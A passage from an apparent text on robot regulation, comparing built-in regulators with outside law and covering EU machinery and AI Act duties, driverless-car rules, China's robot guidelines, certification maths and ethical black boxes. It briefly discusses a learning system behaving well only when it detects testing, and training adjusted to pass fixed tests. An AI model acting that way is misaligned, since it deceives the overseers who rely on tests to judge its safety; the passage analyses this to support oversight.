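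Law copes better with cases that nobody foresaw, because it can set a broad standard and let a judge apply it later. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, observes that old legal institutions such as contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs) have handled major social changes remarkably well. Suppose a hospital robot rolls into a room where a family is sitting with a man who has just died, and loudly offers them lunch. A rule inside the robot would help only if the designers had thought of this and given the robot some way to recognise grief. Without any such rule, the family can still complain, and a manager or a court can decide that the hospital treated them disrespectfully, even if no robot has done this before, but that decision comes after the family has already been distressed.

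### Tampering and challenge

People who control a machine can often switch off its built-in limits. Electric bicycles in the EU normally stop assisting the rider at 25 kilometres an hour, but owners can buy kits that defeat this limit. In the shell-game experiment, changing one line of code turned a helpful robot into a harmful one. A bicycle's owner cannot change the law this way, but the law does not stop the kit from working. It can ban shops from selling the kits and punish riders who use them, but enforcement depends on someone catching the offenders.

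A law is also easier to challenge than a program. Since July 2024, new cars in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs or a digital map and warns the driver, or reduces power, when the car exceeds the limit. A driver can override the system if it mistakes a 50 sign for a 30, and can contest a speeding fine before a court that has to give reasons, but the passenger of a driverless car that misreads the sign can do neither.

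Leenes and colleagues treat the use of technology to enforce rules as one of the main dilemmas in regulating robots, because technology can control behaviour very effectively but may lack legitimacy. Nemitz (2018), in *Constitutional Democracy & Technology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asks which problems people can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable rules from a democratic process. A rule that a manufacturer chooses privately and builds into every machine is enforced very strictly but has no democratic approval.

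### Incentives and correction

Manufacturers have little reason to install a regulator that reduces sales, and some reason to install one that only appears to work. Diesel cars have built-in controls that limit pollution. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million of them that recognised official emissions tests and ran the controls fully only during a test. Researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars polluted far more on the road than in tests, and in 2015 the US environmental regulator accused the company of breaking the law. Outside regulation gave Volkswagen a reason to pass the test and, without an independent check on the road, a reason to cheat on it.

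After a failure, a manufacturer can often correct every machine it has sold within days, but it may wrongly believe the fix worked. Waymo updated its cars after they passed stopped school buses, yet the Austin school district reported further violations. Outside authorities are slower, but they can keep investigating, order a recall, or take a whole fleet out of service. They can also make other companies check for the same fault, whereas a software update helps only its maker's own machines.

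### Why built-in limits are not enough

Vanderelst and Winfield call for legislation because engineering alone cannot prevent people from misusing robots. They also claim that without legislation, the development of ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice. Whether it would depends on how many wrongdoers would otherwise lack the skill to build a harmful robot, which their experiments did not measure.

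A manufacturer can also legally remove a built-in limit that no law requires. For years, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, built no-fly zones into its software that stopped its drones from flying near places such as airports. In January 2025, it replaced most of these limits in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that pilots are responsible for where they fly, and US law had never required the limits. This decision by one company affected a very large number of aircraft.

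Competition can have a similar effect even if every company means well. Suppose two companies sell hospital robots, and one company's regulator makes deliveries 10 per cent slower. Hospitals can easily measure speed but not the quality of a regulator, so they buy the faster robot. The careful company then has to loosen its regulator or lose the market. A law that requires both companies to meet the same standard removes this pressure. On this argument, built-in regulators are necessary because no inspector can watch every action, but they are not sufficient because the people who install them may weaken them to compete or to misuse the system.

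A system that is rewarded for passing tests may learn to behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to do this in emissions tests. A built-in regulator that also learns could develop the same fault, so a company's own tests cannot establish that the system will behave well in use.

Legislators who want to rely on built-in rules sometimes quote Asimov. *Asimov for Lawmakers* (De Cooman and Petit, 2023) draws lessons from his work, but does not conclude that lawmakers should regulate by design.

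### Why outside rules are not enough either

The usual complaint about law is that it cannot keep up, and the AI Act's technical standards are a good example. Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for writing them, and then another in August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties that the standards support.

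Leenes and colleagues warn that premature legislation might hold back useful technology, and that product liability might discourage companies from developing fully autonomous vehicles. They think people often complain that the law is too slow without checking what existing law already covers. Civil liability, for instance, has worked quite well for many new technologies. The complaint is therefore strongest against detailed technical rules, which go out of date quickly, and weakest against general duties such as the duty to sell safe products.

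Another objection to outside regulation is that an inspector can read a program that a person wrote, but cannot tell from the millions of numbers in a trained network what a robot will do in an unfamiliar room. The regulated company also holds most of the evidence, as the dispute over Cruise's crash video showed.

This is a serious objection to inspecting learned policies, but it does not justify leaving everything to a built-in regulator, because most regulators cannot examine a policy's internal workings either. Arkin's governor, for example, checks only the action that the policy proposes. An inspector can likewise concentrate on a simple regulator and worry less about the policy, as engineers do with the Simplex architecture.

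### European rules for machines

Some laws now require built-in regulators. The most direct example is the European Union's binding *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation covers many robots but not cars, aircraft or weapons. It also excludes household appliances that come under certain electrical and radio laws, so it may not cover a care robot sold for home use.

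Under the regulation, most machines need an emergency stop that works at all times and in every mode. It must act as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and makers may not use it as a substitute for other safeguards. Guards must be hard to bypass. If part of a protective device fails, the machine must stop or be prevented from starting. Makers must also consider the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause.

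The regulation's annex adds requirements for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space. It must record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the safety settings in a way that could cause danger, even while the machine is learning. This comes close to requiring a fixed regulator around a learning policy.

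Some machines also need approval from an independent body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories, two of which cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A robot that learns its routes but brakes with a fixed program would not fall into either category, because the learned part does not perform a safety function. Makers therefore have a good reason to keep the regulator simple. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a company could argue that the term excludes a model that stopped learning before sale.

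### The AI Act's duties on oversight and logging

The AI Act sets wider requirements for "high-risk" systems. They must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee them, which includes being able to disregard their output and stop them safely. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using these systems must make sure that the people in charge are competent. This matters because someone who does not understand what the robot is doing can make little use of a stop button.

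These duties are binding law but do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

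The care robot could come under either date. If a company sells it as a medical device that needs independent approval, the date is probably 2028. But if the robot infers distress from the woman's pulse to decide whether to open the curtains, the software that does this might count as emotion recognition. That software, which the designers added for ethical reasons, would then be a high-risk system itself, and the duties would start in 2027.

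The route through regulated products fits safety better than ethics. The amended Act defines a safety function as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A device that stops the robot's arm clearly performs such a function, but one that turns off the bathroom camera does not. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring makers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights, which include privacy.

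The amendment exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct duties and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* presents this as a way to stop the two laws from overlapping. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the new requirements must cover risk management, documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, and industry welcomed the change.

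Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI is replacing mechanical safeguards, and that workers could die if the AI fails. The amendment does require the same level of protection as the AI Act, but whether workers lose any protection depends on what the Commission writes.

### Rules for driverless vehicles

According to Leenes, rules specific to driverless vehicles are arriving gradually, through state laws in the United States and a 2022 EU regulation on type approval. Under type approval, an authority must approve a model before the maker can sell it. American makers instead certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and states set conditions for driverless cars on their roads.

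An outside rule can require a built-in ability, as in California. A 2024 state law, with duties that start in July 2026, lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency services can also mark an area as closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The company can comply only if its cars can receive such an order and act on it.

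Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard, that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027. A standard like this stays useful for longer than a technical rule, but somebody still has to turn it into tests.

Companies sometimes ask for such laws. In 2016 the head of Google's driverless-car programme asked the US Congress for a single national framework to replace the differing state rules. Leenes warns that companies that ask for regulation usually want regulation that suits them.

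### China's guidelines for intelligent robots

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. According to the Global Times, people must be able to supervise a robot at all times and to pause, adjust or stop it when necessary. A robot must be recognisable as a robot and must not pretend to be human. Developers of robots that keep learning should examine how the learning affects human oversight and specify when a person has to confirm an action.

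Under one guideline, developers of companion robots must not train them to prolong use or strengthen emotional attachment. This limit on the robot's goals is stricter than a filter on individual actions, because a robot rewarded for attachment could pursue it through conversations that each seem harmless.

Liu (2026) reports in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* that, under the guidelines, developers should also reassess the risks after the first review if there is a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change in how or where the robot works. They should keep records and, if necessary, repeat the ethics review. Including changes of setting is useful because they can raise the risk even when the software stays the same, as happened when the hospital in the earlier example moved its gym to the robot's corridor.

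Gong Ke, a member of the committee that wrote the guidelines, told Liu that people can sometimes reverse an algorithm's mistake in software, but that a robot's mistake may be an irreversible physical act. The guidelines appear to be advisory, since neither report mentions penalties. The table sets them beside the other rules as they stood in December 2026:

| Rule | Timing | Force |
|---|---|---|
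| EU machinery regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Binding |
| AI Act duties for emotion recognition and other listed uses | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Binding |
| AI Act duties for medical devices, lifts and similar products | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Binding |
| New EU requirements for AI in machinery | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Binding once the Commission adopts them |
| EU type approval for driverless vehicles | Regulation adopted in 2022 | Binding |
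| US state laws on driverless vehicles | Vary by state | Binding within each state |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, full system planned for 2027 | Binding as each part takes effect |
| China's guidelines on intelligent robots | Published on 30 November 2026 | Apparently advisory |

### Certifying the regulator

In certification, an independent body checks a product against stated requirements, usually before anyone can buy it. For a built-in regulator, a thorough assessor would do the following:

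1. List the limits that the regulator has to enforce, and the conditions in which it has to enforce them.
2. Check that its logic enforces them, with a proof where possible.
3. Check that its model matches the real machine, for example by measuring braking distances on wet floors.
4. Check that no other part of the machine can bypass or alter it.
5. Record the exact versions of the software and hardware that passed.

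Testing alone is a slow way to show that failures are rare. If a regulator fails in a fraction p of dangerous situations, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a regulator misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

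The result applies only to the version that passed. For an ordinary machine, this is a minor problem, because the machine in the customer's building is nearly identical to the one in the laboratory. A learning system may differ from it after a week. Suppose a robot receives 20 updates a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of breaking something that the certificate covers. The probability that at least one of them does so is

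1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

After a year, the certificate has a one in three chance of being wrong, and repeating the full set of tests for each update would take 600,000 tests. A single certificate therefore suits a fixed regulator much better than a learned one.

The European Union's machinery regulation deals with change through the term "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures. Makers of learning machines do plan for them to learn, so what such a machine learns would seldom count as a substantial modification. The first assessment therefore has to cover everything the machine might learn, which is realistic only for a robot with a fixed shield.

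The AI Act has the opposite problem, because it can discourage improvements. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Union's amendment, the exemption also covers new units of the same model. A company that knows of a weakness in an older robot's built-in regulator might not fix it, since a thorough redesign could make that robot subject to all the duties. Legislators could avoid this by exempting changes that only make a machine safer, though someone would have to verify that the changes have only that effect.

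### Approving updates

An authority that had to approve every update from scratch would delay urgent repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration has a compromise for medical devices that use AI, in which the manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the likely effects on safety. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that fit it without applying again. Similarly, the AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer specified and documented at the first one.

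Cars in the EU come under a United Nations regulation on software updates. A manufacturer needs an approved process for managing updates and has to consult the authority about any update that affects an approved feature, such as the brakes, but can change the music player freely.

The authority could apply the same principle to a robot with a shield. It would do a full check when the shield or anything it relies on changes, and a shorter test for a new policy.

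Advance plans work less well when the maker cannot describe the change beforehand. A hospital can plan for a robot to learn faster routes, but not for a method nobody expected. The plan can still specify tests that every new version has to pass. But if the robot's training is repeatedly adjusted to pass the same tests, the results will gradually become meaningless, so an independent assessor should hold some tests back and replace them regularly.

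### The ethical black box

Even a good approval process will miss some faults, so investigators need a way to find out why a machine did what it did. In 2017 Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state, including its decisions.

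Suppose the woman falls at ten past three and the care robot does not call the nurse. The black box would let an investigator distinguish several explanations:

- The camera shows her on the floor, but the robot's estimate puts her in her armchair. The robot misread the scene.
- The estimate is correct, but no rule required a call. Someone has to change the rules.
- A rule required a call, but the regulator did not issue one. The regulator itself is faulty.
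- The regulator ordered the call, but the telephone did not connect. The fault is in the equipment.

The record must include both the sensor data and the robot's interpretation of them. With only the interpretation, the record in the first case would not show that she had fallen. In the Cruise crash, investigators could see from the camera images what the software had lost track of.

Storage limits how much the box can keep. One camera recording at 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes of video a day. The robot could keep only the last half hour, which needs less than one gigabyte, and save it permanently after a fall, a collision or an emergency stop. A written log of decisions takes very little space, so the robot could keep it for years.

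Privacy is harder, because a device that records everything in a frail woman's flat is itself an ethical problem. When the bathroom rule switches the camera off, the black box should record only that the rule applied and that the camera was off. An investigator would then know less about a fall in the bathroom, but the designers made the same trade-off when they wrote the rule, and recording more would undo it.

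Existing laws require only parts of such a box. The machinery regulation requires makers to keep data about the safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems for one year. Connected machines must also record intended or malicious changes to their software, according to Conformance's *Machinery Regulation*, so an investigator could find out whether someone had tampered with the regulator. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires cars to record when the system was active and when it asked the driver to take over. These records help establish who was driving, but not why the software chose a particular action.

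Legislators also have to decide who may read the record. The machinery regulation reserves the decision data for showing authorities that the machine complies, which does not directly help an injured person. The EU's new product liability directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, but only after someone has brought a plausible claim. An independent investigator with a right to the data could examine near misses before anyone is hurt.
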